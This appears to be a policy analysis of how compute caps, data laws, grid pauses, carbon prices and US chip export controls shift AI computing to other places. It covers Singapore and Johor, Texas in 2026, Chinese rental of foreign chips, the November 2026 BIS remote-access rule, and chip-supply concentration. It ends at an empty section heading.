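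A language model assigned the levels after reading the full text of each law. A human reviewer checked 20 laws and agreed with the model on all of them. However, when the model was given the two most different versions of its instructions, it reached the same answer on whether a law met level 4 in only 86% of cases. Random errors of this kind would tend to hide an effect rather than create one.

The study then compared openings before and after each country adopted such a law, using countries that never adopted one or adopted one later to estimate what would have happened without it.

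| Countries | Extra openings a year | Standard error | Change from earlier average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.68 | 0.97 | +21% |
| Closer to final demand | 1.33 | 0.66 | +33% |
| Further from final demand | 0.08 | 0.29 | +3% |
| Higher GDP | 1.05 | 0.58 | +22% |

Only economies close to final demand, where many industries sell to consumers, show a clear response. Such industries presumably hold more personal data. The average estimate for all countries is less than about twice its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance.

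Even the 33% figure is uncertain, because Kässi and Lehdonvirta compared six subgroups, which makes a chance result more likely. After they corrected for this, the probability of seeing such a large effect by chance was 18%. It fell to 0.1% when they also limited the influence of the most extreme country-years, so the finding depends on how one treats a few building booms.

Other checks support it. Openings weren't already rising faster in these countries before the laws. Cryptocurrency mines, which process no personal data, didn't respond, and they probably would have if governments had been trying to attract all kinds of data centres. Openings in neighbouring countries didn't change either. That test covers moves within a region, such as from Germany to Ireland, but not from Europe to the United States. Kässi and Lehdonvirta consider such distant moves unlikely because signals between continents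 typically take more than 80 to 100 milliseconds, compared with under 20 within a region. This is a good argument for most cloud services, but it doesn't apply to training.

### How building can rise while compute falls

To explain these results, Kässi and Lehdonvirta model a company that buys computing at home for a price pL and abroad for a lower price pR. The law requires at least a share ω of its computing to take place at home, so the average price is

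p = pR + ω(pL − pR)

A stricter law raises ω and therefore the average price, and the company buys less computing in total. Computing at home is ω times that total, so it could rise or fall. It rises if

pR(1 − α + αω) > αωpL

where α, a number between 0 and 1, is higher when the benefit of extra compute diminishes more slowly. In other words, domestic computing grows as long as it isn't too much more expensive than foreign computing.

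For example, suppose α is 0.5, foreign computing costs 1 per unit, and the law raises the required domestic share from 20% to 60%:

| | Before | After, home price 1.2 | After, home price 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total compute | 100 | 86 | 33 |
| Compute at home | 20 | 52 | 20 |
| Compute abroad | 80 | 34 | 13 |

With a small price difference, domestic computing more than doubles, while the total done by the country's companies falls by 14%. A country could therefore have a data-centre boom after passing a law that reduced its companies' computing.

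Kässi and Lehdonvirta's demand curve can be used to sketch the effects of a compute cap, though they don't model one. Suppose a developer would use 100 units at home without a cap, and a cap allows 60. If computing abroad costs 5% more, the developer buys about 31 of the 40 lost units there, a leakage rate of 77%. If it costs 20% more, the developer buys about 9 units and leakage is 24%. Above a premium of about 29%, it buys none. Leakage can therefore depend strongly on a modest difference in cost. These figures leave out the fixed cost of setting up abroad, which would reduce leakage, and a developer racing to build the best model might accept a much higher premium.

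Kässi and Lehdonvirta say little about where frontier training would go. They note that it needs specialised chips, which they leave out of their model, and that a data law could bring ordinary computing work back to a country while leaving it just as dependent on foreign frontier compute. A developer avoiding a cap would be freer to use distant sites than the companies in their study, but fewer sites would be large enough.

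### Singapore's pause and the growth of Johor

Singapore is the closest thing to a natural experiment on what happens when a country stops approving new data centres. Its government did so in 2019 because data centres were using so much electricity, about 7% of the national total by 2020. It ended the pause in January 2022 but continued to ration capacity. In July 2023 it awarded about 80 megawatts to four applicants. In 2024, when total capacity had reached about 1.4 gigawatts, it announced plans for at least another 300 megawatts.

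Johor, the Malaysian state across a narrow strait from Singapore, had about 10 megawatts of data-centre capacity in 2021, according to the research firm DC Byte. By 2024 the firm counted more than 1,300 megawatts, including sites that were under construction or only planned. A few hundred megawatts were operating.

The geography makes displacement very plausible, because a data centre in Johor can serve customers in Singapore with almost no added delay. Singapore-based operators such as Princeton Digital Group chose Johor for large new campuses. The timing is less clear, because Johor still had almost no data centres two years into the pause, and most of its growth came after Singapore had begun approving projects again. Construction time would explain part of the lag, and the later rationing could have kept pushing projects to Johor. But the boom also coincided with the surge in demand for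 AI computing after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

Johor also had cheaper land, electricity and water than Singapore. Malaysia offered tax incentives, and from 2023 its national electricity company fast-tracked connections for data centres. Chinese companies became important tenants too. The Indonesian island of Batam is about as close to Singapore but attracted far less capacity, so being near Singapore during its pause was not enough to draw data centres on Johor's scale.

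The size of the boom also suggests that much of it wasn't displaced from Singapore. Johor built or planned nearly as much capacity in three years as Singapore had accumulated over decades. The pause could explain all of that only if Singapore, which is short of land and power, had been on course to almost double its capacity. Nobody seems to have published a credible estimate of how much Singapore would have built without the pause, so the leakage rate is unknown.

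Singapore's pause shows that a neighbouring country can go from almost no data-centre capacity to campuses of hundreds of megawatts within about five years. Frontier training could move to any country with power and chips. But a developer would have less to move under a training cap. Singapore stopped new data centres of every kind and left existing ones unrestricted, whereas a cap would restrict training at every site, old or new, without stopping construction.

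### What carbon pricing did to factories

The EU's carbon market has produced better evidence on whether companies move or adapt. Since 2005, power stations and large factories have had to hold an allowance for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. The scheme covers plants above certain sizes, such as those whose boilers and furnaces have a combined heat input above 20 megawatts, so fairly similar companies fall on both sides of the thresholds. In *Does Pricing Carbon Mitigate Climate Change?* (2024), Colmer, Martin and colleagues matched covered French manufacturers with similar uncovered ones and compared how their emissions changed.

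Covered companies reduced their emissions by 14 to 16% relative to uncovered companies. The study then tested separately whether they had made production cleaner or moved it elsewhere, the same two responses that the decomposition of home compute separates. Emissions per unit of output fell, and the companies had invested in cleaner production. The study found no evidence that they had outsourced production to uncovered companies or to other countries, and no detectable fall in their economic activity.

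This is probably the strongest evidence in the section that a limit can make companies more efficient without sending work abroad. But the limit was mild, because companies received many of their allowances free during the years studied, and any company that ran short could buy more, usually for less than €30 a tonne. Cleaner equipment was also already on the market. A modest permit price on compute would be similar, but under a ban on training runs above a certain size, a developer could not buy permission to exceed the limit.

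Factories are also harder to move than AI development. A French manufacturer that left would lose most of what it spent on its plant, whereas AI developers can build their next sites elsewhere.

Other studies of carbon pricing have mostly found moderate leakage. *Carbon leakage in AI-driven data center growth* (Schmid, Coroamă and colleagues, 2025) cites an OECD estimate that leakage through trade offsets about 13% of domestic emission reductions, about half the average in the modelling studies that Chen and colleagues reviewed. Schmid and colleagues also cite Saussay and Sato, who found that differences in energy prices usually had no measurable effect on where companies invested, especially between industrialised countries, but had a stronger effect in energy-intensive industries. Most of this research comes from years when carbon prices were low.

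### How much AI work could leave carbon-priced regions

Schmid and colleagues, working mainly at the Swiss consultancy INFRAS for Germany's environment agency, also asked how much AI work could move to avoid carbon prices. They found no earlier study of carbon leakage from data centres, so they worked from estimates of electricity use. Their calculation has three steps:

1. Estimate how much electricity AI uses worldwide. They took 43 terawatt-hours for 2024, the middle of a wide range of estimates, and 304 for 2028.
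2. Estimate how much of that work could move. For 2024 they assumed that training and inference used equal amounts, and that 60% of training and 40% of inference could move, or 21.5 terawatt-hours in all.
3. Check whether other data centres have room. Experts they interviewed put the use of AI chips at 80% or more, which leaves at most 20% idle, or 8.6 terawatt-hours.

The third step sets the limit: in 2024, no more than 8.6 of the 43 terawatt-hours could have moved at short notice. For 2028, the same method gives 60.8 of 304. (The study's figure for movable work in 2028, 138 terawatt-hours, seems to swap the shares of training and inference. Its stated assumptions give about 120. Either is well above 60.8, so the limit doesn't change.)

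Schmid and colleagues assumed the 60% and 40% figures because they found no measurements of how much AI work can move. They rated training as more mobile because it is rarely urgent, although moving very large datasets is slow and some data can't legally leave a country.

Luo and Yang (2026), in *AI Inference as Relocatable Electricity Demand*, explain in more detail why inference is less mobile. In their model, a request can run at a distant site only if the total delay stays within what the user will tolerate:

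total delay = delay to the local server + m × delay to the distant site + queue + processing time

Here m is the number of exchanges between the local server and the distant site. At 100 milliseconds each, one exchange adds a barely noticeable tenth of a second, but an AI agent that needs 20 would take two seconds longer. Moving a long conversation can also mean recomputing everything said so far. These delays do not limit training. Luo and Yang tested the model with a simulation rather than data from real services.

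The worldwide limit of 8.6 terawatt-hours hides a large difference between jurisdictions. Schmid and colleagues estimate that the United States has about 42% of the electricity use of large data centres, China 20% and the EU 16%, and they assume AI is distributed in the same way. Their figures for 2024 can be used to compare the training that could leave a jurisdiction with the room available elsewhere:

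| Where the limit applies | AI electricity use (TWh) | Training that could move (TWh) | Spare capacity elsewhere (TWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 1.8 | 0.5 | 8.2 |
| EU | 6.9 | 2.1 | 7.2 |
| United States | 18.1 | 5.4 | 5.0 |

On these assumptions, the rest of the world could have taken all the movable training from Germany or the EU. It could have taken about 92% of the movable training from the United States, but only by using idle chips in China. Without China, the spare capacity falls to about 3.3 terawatt-hours, or 60% of the movable US training. A limit in a large AI country would therefore push a smaller share of training abroad in the short run than the same limit in a small one.

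This calculation is misleading for frontier training. Idle capacity is spread over many data centres, and a developer can't easily combine a few hundred spare chips at each into one large run, so quick relocation is harder than calculated. But a developer under a training cap wouldn't need idle chips abroad if it could train on foreign chips already in use and move the customer requests they were handling to its home data centres.

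Schmid and colleagues conclude that leakage from carbon pricing is probably moderate, mainly because data centres and AI companies can pass extra costs on to customers, and because companies in a fast-growing industry care more about market share than about small savings. The extra cost is also small for developers. By their upper estimate, the rise in carbon prices between 2018 and 2021 added about 11% to German data centres' electricity costs in 2022. They cite estimates that energy made up about 6% of the cost of developing GPT-4 at American prices, so an 11% rise in energy costs would add less than 1% to the total. One expert told them that even the much larger rise in European energy prices in 2022 and 2023 didn't lead many tenants of shared data centres to move abroad.

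They add that getting enough electricity on time probably matters more to developers than its price. These priorities help explain why a carbon price moves little AI work, but they suggest a binding cap would move much more, because it would directly threaten developers' market share.

### The Texas pause of August 2026

On 3 August 2026, Texas Governor Greg Abbott paused new data-centre connections to the grid run by ERCOT, which serves most of the state, while officials audited the projects. More than 1,800 projects were waiting to connect, about 90% of them data centres, according to Jacobs's *Texas hits pause on 1,800 data center projects*. Their requests totalled 474 gigawatts. Texas's record electricity demand was 91 gigawatts, according to Casper's *Texas Governor Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending Audit* (2026). On 21 September, Abbott told the state's environmental regulator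 to stop issuing data-centre permits indefinitely, according to Mondaq's *Texas Governor Directs A Halt On Data Center Permitting* (2026).

BloombergNEF analysts estimated that the pause in Texas put 20% of planned US data-centre capacity at risk of delay (Walton, 2026, *Texas data center pause puts 20% of US pipeline at risk*). The estimate doesn't measure relocation, though, and there seems to be no public record so far of a project leaving Texas because of the pause.

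One reason may be that developers had little time to leave. The environmental regulator resumed normal reviews on 16 November, eight weeks after Abbott's order. The first permit it issued after that appears to have gone to SpaceX for a $24 billion data centre, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*. A company that expects a pause to last a few months has good reason to wait, because finding another site and getting permits and a grid connection there could easily take longer.

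Some developers could also still build in Texas during the pause. The August order exempted projects with their own power supply, because they didn't need a grid connection, and it didn't cover sites outside ERCOT's territory, such as El Paso. IBTimes UK's *Texas 'AI Epicentre' Pauses Data Center Connections* describes on-site gas generators as the remaining workaround. Abbott's September order was meant to stop environmental permits as well, but campaign groups reported that within days the regulator had mailed preliminary approvals for three gas-fired power projects that would supply data centres. Abbott's press secretary replied that no permits had been approved, according to Kern's (2026) *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze*.

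The 474 gigawatts is a poor starting point for estimating displacement. Kern reports that the chair of the state's utility commission said in June that much of this demand would never arrive. One planned data centre may also appear in the queue several times, and Texas law now makes applicants disclose duplicate requests elsewhere in the state. A developer that withdraws an application may have moved the project, cancelled it or dropped a duplicate.

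The audit could provide better figures. In August, Texas planned to examine up to 300 projects (Cobler, 2026, *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data center proposals*). By early November, ERCOT had answers from 93% of 465 projects, and it was due to report its findings on 10 December (La Nación, *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*). A longer test may also follow, because Gina Hinojosa, who beat Abbott in the November election and takes office in January, has promised to keep approvals paused until legislators pass new laws.

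If projects leave, they may go to other American states before going abroad, though some of those states are also restricting new data centres. DCD's *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit* reports that New York began a year-long halt in July, and that Loudoun County in Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centres, voted in September to pause new applications. Moves between states would show that developers are willing to relocate, but not how many would go to another country, where they would face different laws and perhaps American export controls.

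A grid pause affects frontier training more than most computing, because few places can supply hundreds of megawatts to one site. But developers can still train at sites that already have power. Kern reports that Oracle had delivered six of the eight buildings at its campus in Abilene, Texas, by September. Epoch AI puts their capacity at 618 megawatts. On the power figures used earlier, that could run about 410,000 H100s, which could complete a 10^26 FLOP run in about a week. A training cap would also apply to Abilene, and a developer couldn't avoid it by installing its own gas turbines.

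## How Chinese developers moved training to rented chips abroad

The United States designed its chip controls to slow AI development in China, whereas grid pauses and carbon prices affect AI training only incidentally. China's experience is therefore the closest thing to a natural experiment on limiting compute, although a foreign government imposed the limit and China's own government opposes it. The controls also restrict only which chips Chinese companies can get and set no limit on the size of the models they train with them.

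### Why the controls missed rental

To rent chips abroad, a Chinese developer needs little more than a contract and an internet connection. For example, a data-centre company in Malaysia buys Nvidia chips and rents them to a Chinese developer, which supervises the training run from China. The chips never enter China, and no Chinese company owns them.

American rules dealt with where chips went and who acquired them. In October 2023, BIS barred exports of advanced chips to other countries if the chips were "for an entity" with headquarters in China. As National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains, the rule did not specify whether chips were "for" a Chinese company that only rented time on them. BIS knew about the gap, and that same month it asked the public how to treat cloud services used to train AI, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Imposes Significant New Controls On Advanced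 Semiconductors* (2023).

In May 2025, BIS warned suppliers that training a model for a Chinese company on rented chips was a sign of possible weapons or military-intelligence use, as Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* reports. The warning did not forbid ordinary commercial training. According to *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升* (2026), an article in the Chinese business magazine Caijing, companies could still break American law by renting controlled chips while on a US sanctions list, hiding the real customer behind a shell company, or smuggling the chips into China.

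Owning chips abroad was much harder than renting them. In January 2026, BIS began reviewing certain chip exports to China case by case instead of presuming refusal, under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). But BIS still presumed refusal for Chinese-owned data centres outside China, according to the research institute CFR. ByteDance and Alibaba applied to install 1.12 million of Nvidia's H200 chips in their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. BIS returned the applications without acting on them, according to the newsletter ChinaTalk.

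Chinese companies could also rent chips inside the United States. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, explains that BIS has little power over this, because selling chips to an American company within the United States is not an export. Tan thinks Chinese companies probably prefer to rent in other countries because American intelligence agencies can see more of what happens in American data centres.

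The Remote Access Security Act, a bill in Congress, would treat remote access to chips as an export and so let BIS require licences for rental abroad and in the United States. The House passed a first version in 2024, but it stalled in the Senate. The House passed a revised version by 369 to 22 in January 2026, and Caijing reported in August that it was still before the Senate. If the Senate doesn't pass it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress.

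### How much computing Chinese companies rent

Contracts vary widely in size. Tan cites a report that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, at an Indonesian data centre. In December 2025, Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 Blackwell chips.

Tan considers INF Tech's cluster large enough to fine-tune frontier models but far too small to train new ones. Whether it is too small depends on how much compute a frontier model requires. A Blackwell chip performs a little over twice as many operations per second as an H100, so the cluster's 2,300 chips could complete a training run of 10^25 FLOP in about eight weeks. A run of 10^26 FLOP would take them a year and a half, while Tencent's 15,000 chips could complete it in about three months.

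In November 2026, ChinaTalk used a model to estimate that chips rented abroad supplied about a fifth of China's AI compute. They made up a third of the compute that China could use to train the most advanced models, or roughly the computing capacity of 1.2 million H100 chips. Anthropic was using about that much at the end of 2025. The share is higher for training these models because rented chips are in much larger clusters than Chinese-made ones.

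ChinaTalk calls its results illustrative. The model counts only clusters of more than 2,000 chips as frontier compute, and it counts installed chips regardless of what tenants use them for. Data-centre companies rarely name their customers, so ChinaTalk often had to infer which sites had Chinese tenants.

The largest sites are close together. ChinaTalk used Epoch AI's data on individual data centres and found that sites in Johor and on Batam with probable Chinese tenants added about 700,000 H100-equivalents between January and October 2026. Three Johor sites hold about 94% of the overseas compute that Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants. DayOne runs two of them, and Bridge Data Centres runs the third. But a large campus is easier to track than a few thousand chips in a shared building, so the true concentration is probably lower.

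Other estimates vary widely. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, from May 2026, estimates between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents, with the low end more likely. The research firm SemiAnalysis expected foreign leasing by China's largest cloud companies to double to nearly 4 gigawatts by 2029, according to ChinaTalk. That implies about 2 gigawatts now, enough for about 1.3 million H100s on the power figures used earlier. This is close to ChinaTalk's estimate, although Blackwell chips would provide more computing from the same power.

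In April, ChinaTalk had estimated that more than a third of all Chinese compute was rented. The lower November estimate comes from a new model, so it doesn't show that companies were renting less.

### How much of it the controls caused

The timing suggests that the controls caused much of the renting. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ten importers of AI chips as the United States tightened its restrictions on China, according to National Law Review. Chinese companies couldn't install such chips in their own data centres in those countries, so renting was their main legal way to use them.

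Sales figures for Singapore are weaker evidence. Ryan Fedasiuk of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, told Hindustan Times that Singapore accounted for nearly 20% of Nvidia's revenue in 2025 although no major AI developer is headquartered there. But Caijing, citing Nvidia's filings, reports that more than 99% of the chips billed to Singapore went elsewhere. Johor's growth also had other causes, including Singapore's pause on new data centres.

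If the 1.2 million rented H100-equivalents are a fifth of Chinese companies' total compute, about 4.8 million are in China. Calculating a leakage rate would require an estimate of how much compute these companies would have had at home without the controls. Nobody knows that number, so the table shows how the rate depends on it.

| Assumed compute in China without the controls (H100-equivalents) | Fall caused by the controls | Leakage rate |
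|---|---|---|
| 6 million | 1.2 million | 100% |
| 8 million | 3.2 million | 38% |
| 12 million | 7.2 million | 17% |

These rates are correct only if the controls caused all of the rental. Some of it would probably have happened anyway, because companies such as ByteDance have many users outside China, so the true rate in each row is lower.

Even the 4.8 million implied by ChinaTalk's estimates is uncertain. China's industry ministry put the country's AI computing capacity at 2,185 exaflops (2,185 billion billion operations per second) in June 2026, according to Caijing. If that figure refers to 16-bit calculations, it equals about 2.2 million H100s, less than half of ChinaTalk's total. Rented chips would then make up about 35% of the total instead of 20%.

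### Training abroad, running models at home

People in the data-centre industry told Caijing that many Chinese AI companies train their models abroad and run them at home. The Chinese term for this, *waixun neitui*, means roughly "train outside, infer inside". Training a large model takes many of the best chips working together, but weaker chips are often enough to run it. Caijing reports that China has plenty of low- and mid-range computing but not enough high-end capacity for very large models. Only 71.4% of the rack space in China's computing centres was in use in June 2026.

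Chinese companies train abroad because the best chips are there. Developers under a domestic training cap might divide their work in the same way to avoid the cap, even if they had equally good chips at home.

According to ChinaTalk, Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, found signs of Blackwell chips in six leading models from four Chinese developers. The developers could have obtained these chips only by renting them abroad or smuggling them into China. His analysis is therefore good evidence that they got around the controls, but it can't show how much of their training moved abroad, because smuggled chips add to compute inside China.

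### The hardware behind Kimi K3

The best-known case is Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters from the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI. Caijing reports that it came close to the best American models in several evaluations and beat them in some respects. On 22 July 2026, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, wrote on X that Moonshot had trained the model on a cluster of Nvidia GB300 chips in Thailand to get around American export controls. He also accused the company of distilling an Anthropic model.

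China's foreign ministry replied the next day. In the statement quoted by Caijing, its spokesman attributed Chinese AI to self-reliance and openness and objected to politicising technology, but neither confirmed nor denied the use of chips in Thailand. Gear Live points out that nobody has tested Kratsios's allegation in a legal proceeding.

Press reports also connect Kimi K3 with an Alibaba cluster of about 20,000 chips. If those were Blackwell chips, the cluster could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about nine weeks; with H100s it would take nearly five months. These reports and the account of training in Thailand could both be true, for example if Moonshot used different clusters for different stages of training. There seems to be no public evidence of how many chips Moonshot used in Thailand, who owned them or how much of the training took place there, so the foreign share of Kimi K3's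 compute is unknown.

Even if Kratsios is right about Thailand, Moonshot may not have broken the law. Caijing interprets the rules in force at the time as generally allowing customers to rent chips there unless they were on a sanctions list or had hidden their identity. BIS now says the 2023 rule already covered this kind of rental, but Morrison Foerster calls that position contestable.

Suppliers in Europe reportedly asked Moonshot to pay 30 to 50% more upfront, which gives some idea of what it costs a Chinese developer to move training abroad. If a four-year contract normally requires 20% of the total price in advance, the increase would raise that to between 26 and 30%. If the extra money counted towards later rent, Moonshot would lose the use of it for about two years on average, which would cost 1.2 to 2% of the contract price at 10% annual interest. If the supplier kept it as an additional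 charge, the cost would be 6 to 10%.

In the earlier sketch based on Kässi and Lehdonvirta's demand curve, developers replaced about three-quarters of their lost compute abroad when compute there cost 5% more, and about a quarter when it cost 20% more. A larger deposit alone would therefore do little to discourage relocation. But a start-up might have trouble finding the cash. A supplier that asks for more money in advance may also be worried that new American rules will end the contract early.

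### The rule of November 2026

BIS (2026) announced a rule on remote access on 15 November and released the text the next day. The stated aim was to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. Unusually, the announcement said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed BIS to issue it. WilmerHale sees this as a sign of disagreement within the government. Fedasiuk says Commerce considered regulating computing services as early as the mid-2000s, until its lawyers concluded that it lacked the authority.

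The rule still regulates hardware. Anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips now needs a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere abroad will use the chips to give Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing. They also need one if the computing is for companies from Macau or other countries under American arms embargoes. A company counts as Chinese if its headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, so it can't avoid the rule by opening a subsidiary in Singapore.

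The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each calculation. An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second and so scores about 16,000:

12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750 H100s

ChinaTalk's figure is about 760. Under the assumptions used earlier, a cluster of 750 H100s would take about 13 months to complete a run of 10^25 FLOP, so a developer couldn't train a competitive frontier model on it.

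A developer couldn't avoid the limit by spreading one training run over several connected sites, because the rule counts data centres that share work as one. But it might still divide separate experiments or customer requests among unconnected sites, each below the limit.

The rule covers access through intermediaries and applies to chips already installed in data centres, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). If a data centre in Johor starts serving a Chinese customer above the limit, it needs a licence even if its chips arrived years earlier. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that a licence is required when someone uses the chips to train models for Chinese companies. Otherwise a Chinese developer could avoid the rule by hiring a foreign company to run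 the training.

Under the export rules, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, so suppliers can't avoid the rule by not asking questions. They must ask about a foreign data centre's customers and treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign.

Data centres that were already providing more than the limit to Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after 19 November, to obtain a licence. Those that don't will "face future export restrictions". BIS expects about a hundred more licence applications a year and will decide them case by case, but it has not stated the criteria, according to ChinaTalk.

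The rule requires a separate licence for chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because BIS considers the risk of diversion there unusually high. Fedasiuk says the four Asian countries have been hubs for smuggling chips to China or renting them to Chinese developers. He is less sure about Brazil, but points to its growing computing capacity and its looser rules on disclosing who runs a business. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains that the commerce secretary can add more countries after consulting other officials. The Vanguard USA reports that BIS also said it would watch for governments that tolerate evasion and might respond with import restrictions.

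The table applies the rule to some hypothetical contracts with a Chinese company:

| Contract | Licence needed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia | Yes | Well above the limit |
| 500 H100s in Japan | No | Below the limit |
| 20,000 H100s in Johor, used only to recommend videos | No | Exempt use |
| 20,000 H100s in Virginia | No | The rule covers only data centres abroad |

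ChinaTalk expects BIS to close the Virginia gap, but BIS has limited powers over domestic sales and may need the Remote Access Security Act to do so. If Chinese companies do start renting chips in Virginia, their training will move to the United States, the country that imposed the limit, where American agencies can watch it more easily.

The exemption in the third row, for "commercial recommender systems", could matter more. It covers chips that a company uses only to rank, filter or suggest content, but the same chips could train a language model. DayOne, which runs the two largest Johor sites, earns 69% of its revenue from a company that owns a popular short-video platform. ChinaTalk thinks this is ByteDance, which uses recommender systems on a very large scale and also develops frontier models. BIS could apply the exemption strictly only if it knew what a tenant was using its chips for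 inside someone else's data centre.

### How much the rule could slow China

ChinaTalk measures the rule's effect as the delay in China's frontier compute reaching a given level. By the end of 2028, that delay would be a little more than a month for every 10% of China's rented compute that the rule actually stops, or a little over five months if it stops half.

The share of rented compute the rule stops depends on which chips it covers, how many licences BIS grants and how many companies evade it. Suppose the rule covers 95% of rented compute, BIS licenses a fifth of that, and companies keep 30% of the rest through evasion. The rule then stops 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 53%. If BIS licensed half and companies kept 60% of the rest, the rule would stop only 19%, and the delay would be about two months. Uncertainty about this share accounts for around half of the spread in ChinaTalk's results.

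ChinaTalk expects Chinese models to lag in capability by less time than Chinese developers lag in compute. Developers that are behind can learn from published methods, distil stronger models or perhaps steal their weights. They would still need chips to serve the resulting models to many customers.

### Enforcement so far

American pressure was affecting contracts even before the rule. BIS investigators began examining Chinese companies' use of foreign data centres in August, according to Caijing. In early November, Oracle cancelled a reported five-year lease of 100,000 chips to Tencent after US officials expressed concern. Officials could stop that lease by persuading one company because rental depends on a few large suppliers that also do business with the United States.

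Less visible intermediaries are harder to police. The Commerce and Justice Departments have confirmed a criminal investigation into Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that has reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips. At one point it was due to rent 68.4 megawatts of capacity from Bridge in Malaysia. On the power figures used earlier, that is enough to run about 45,000 H100s, around 60 times the rule's limit. Tan adds that shell companies can conceal a customer's owners and that BIS already has too few staff to check physical exports properly. Data-centre companies will therefore have to do much of the checking, even though they lose revenue when they turn a customer away.

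Political support for enforcement is also uncertain. ChinaTalk reports that critics accuse Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick of stalling a crackdown on chip diversion. A week after BIS released the rule, Trump pressed Nvidia's board into reinstating Jensen Huang, who had stepped down as its head during a scandal over diversion and espionage.

China could retaliate against enforcement. In 2025 it responded to an expansion of American export controls by restricting exports of rare earths, which the American defence industry needs for magnets. Fedasiuk argues that retaliating this time would be awkward, because Beijing says Chinese developers don't depend on foreign compute.

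No penalty under the rule seems to have become public by early December. Data centres with existing Chinese customers can keep serving them until the February deadline, so the Johor sites could still be training Chinese models legally.

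## What a concentrated chip supply does to leakage

The November rule can restrict a data centre in Johor because nearly every advanced AI chip comes from the same few companies. This concentration makes it hard for a developer to train abroad if the governments with power over those companies object. But it also means buyers around the world compete for the same chips. If a cap made American developers buy fewer chips, suppliers would look for customers elsewhere, and foreign developers could get more even if no American company moved.

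### The chokepoints

A company such as Nvidia designs an AI chip and sends the design to a foundry, a factory that makes chips for other companies. The foundry uses lithography machines to print the circuits on silicon wafers. The finished chip also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory that sit beside the processor and feed it data quickly. A few suppliers dominate each stage:

| Stage | Main suppliers | Concentration | Governments with most control |
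|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia | Over 60% of the world's AI compute | United States |
| Fabrication | TSMC | 72.5% of foundry sales; almost all leading AI chips | Taiwan, United States |
| Lithography | ASML | Only maker of the machines needed for the most advanced chips | Netherlands, United States |
| Memory | Samsung, SK hynix, Micron | 88% of DRAM sales | South Korea, United States |

The figures for Nvidia's compute and TSMC's AI chips come from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026) reports that TSMC's share of foundry sales was a record. That share covers all chips, including those for phones, so it understates TSMC's share of AI chip production. Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins's *Compute North vs. Compute South* identifies ASML of the Netherlands as the only producer of the most advanced chipmaking machines.

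The memory figure is for DRAM, the ordinary working memory that manufacturers stack to make HBM. In the third quarter of 2026, Samsung had 38% of DRAM sales, SK hynix 29%, Micron 21% and China's CXMT 9%, according to The Korea Times' *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (2026). The HBM market is probably more concentrated, because CXMT has only recently started making HBM in quantity.

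Nvidia's main rival in computing capacity is Google, whose chips are also American. Broadcom, which supplies them, shipped about 800,000 in the third quarter of 2026, with a combined capacity of 2 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. A developer that switched from Nvidia to Google would still depend on American export policy.

The United States also claims authority over many goods made elsewhere. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* describes a December 2024 rule that extended American controls to chipmaking tools from any country if they contained even one American chip. The same month, BIS restricted sales of HBM to China, even though Huawei's supply came from South Korea.

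Allies don't always follow US export controls. By early 2025 the Netherlands and Japan had restricted spare parts and upgrades for advanced chipmaking machines in China, but they had refused to stop their companies from servicing machines already there. The toolmakers argued that Chinese engineers would otherwise take over the work. The United States can therefore block finished chips more easily than it can stop another country from making its own.

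American rules can still affect foreign manufacturers quickly. The November 2026 rule closed a route that let foundries clear advanced chips for Chinese designers without a licence. TSMC and Samsung then began pausing shipments to ByteDance, Baidu and even phone makers such as Xiaomi, according to ChinaTalk.

### Where the compute is

About 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips made there, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. MUFG's *Relative AI Computational Power* (2026) puts the EU below 5%. Epoch AI earlier estimated that China had 15% of the performance of the world's large AI clusters in May 2025. That figure comes from a different dataset, so China's share hasn't necessarily fallen.

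Ownership is similarly concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Some of that compute is outside the United States, where a cap limited to American territory would not apply.

Where new chips go matters more than where existing ones are. Stanford HAI puts the world's AI compute at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, while Epoch AI expects Nvidia alone to ship 23 million in 2026. A cap that redirected even a modest share of a year's production could considerably change other countries' capacity.

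### Leakage through chip prices

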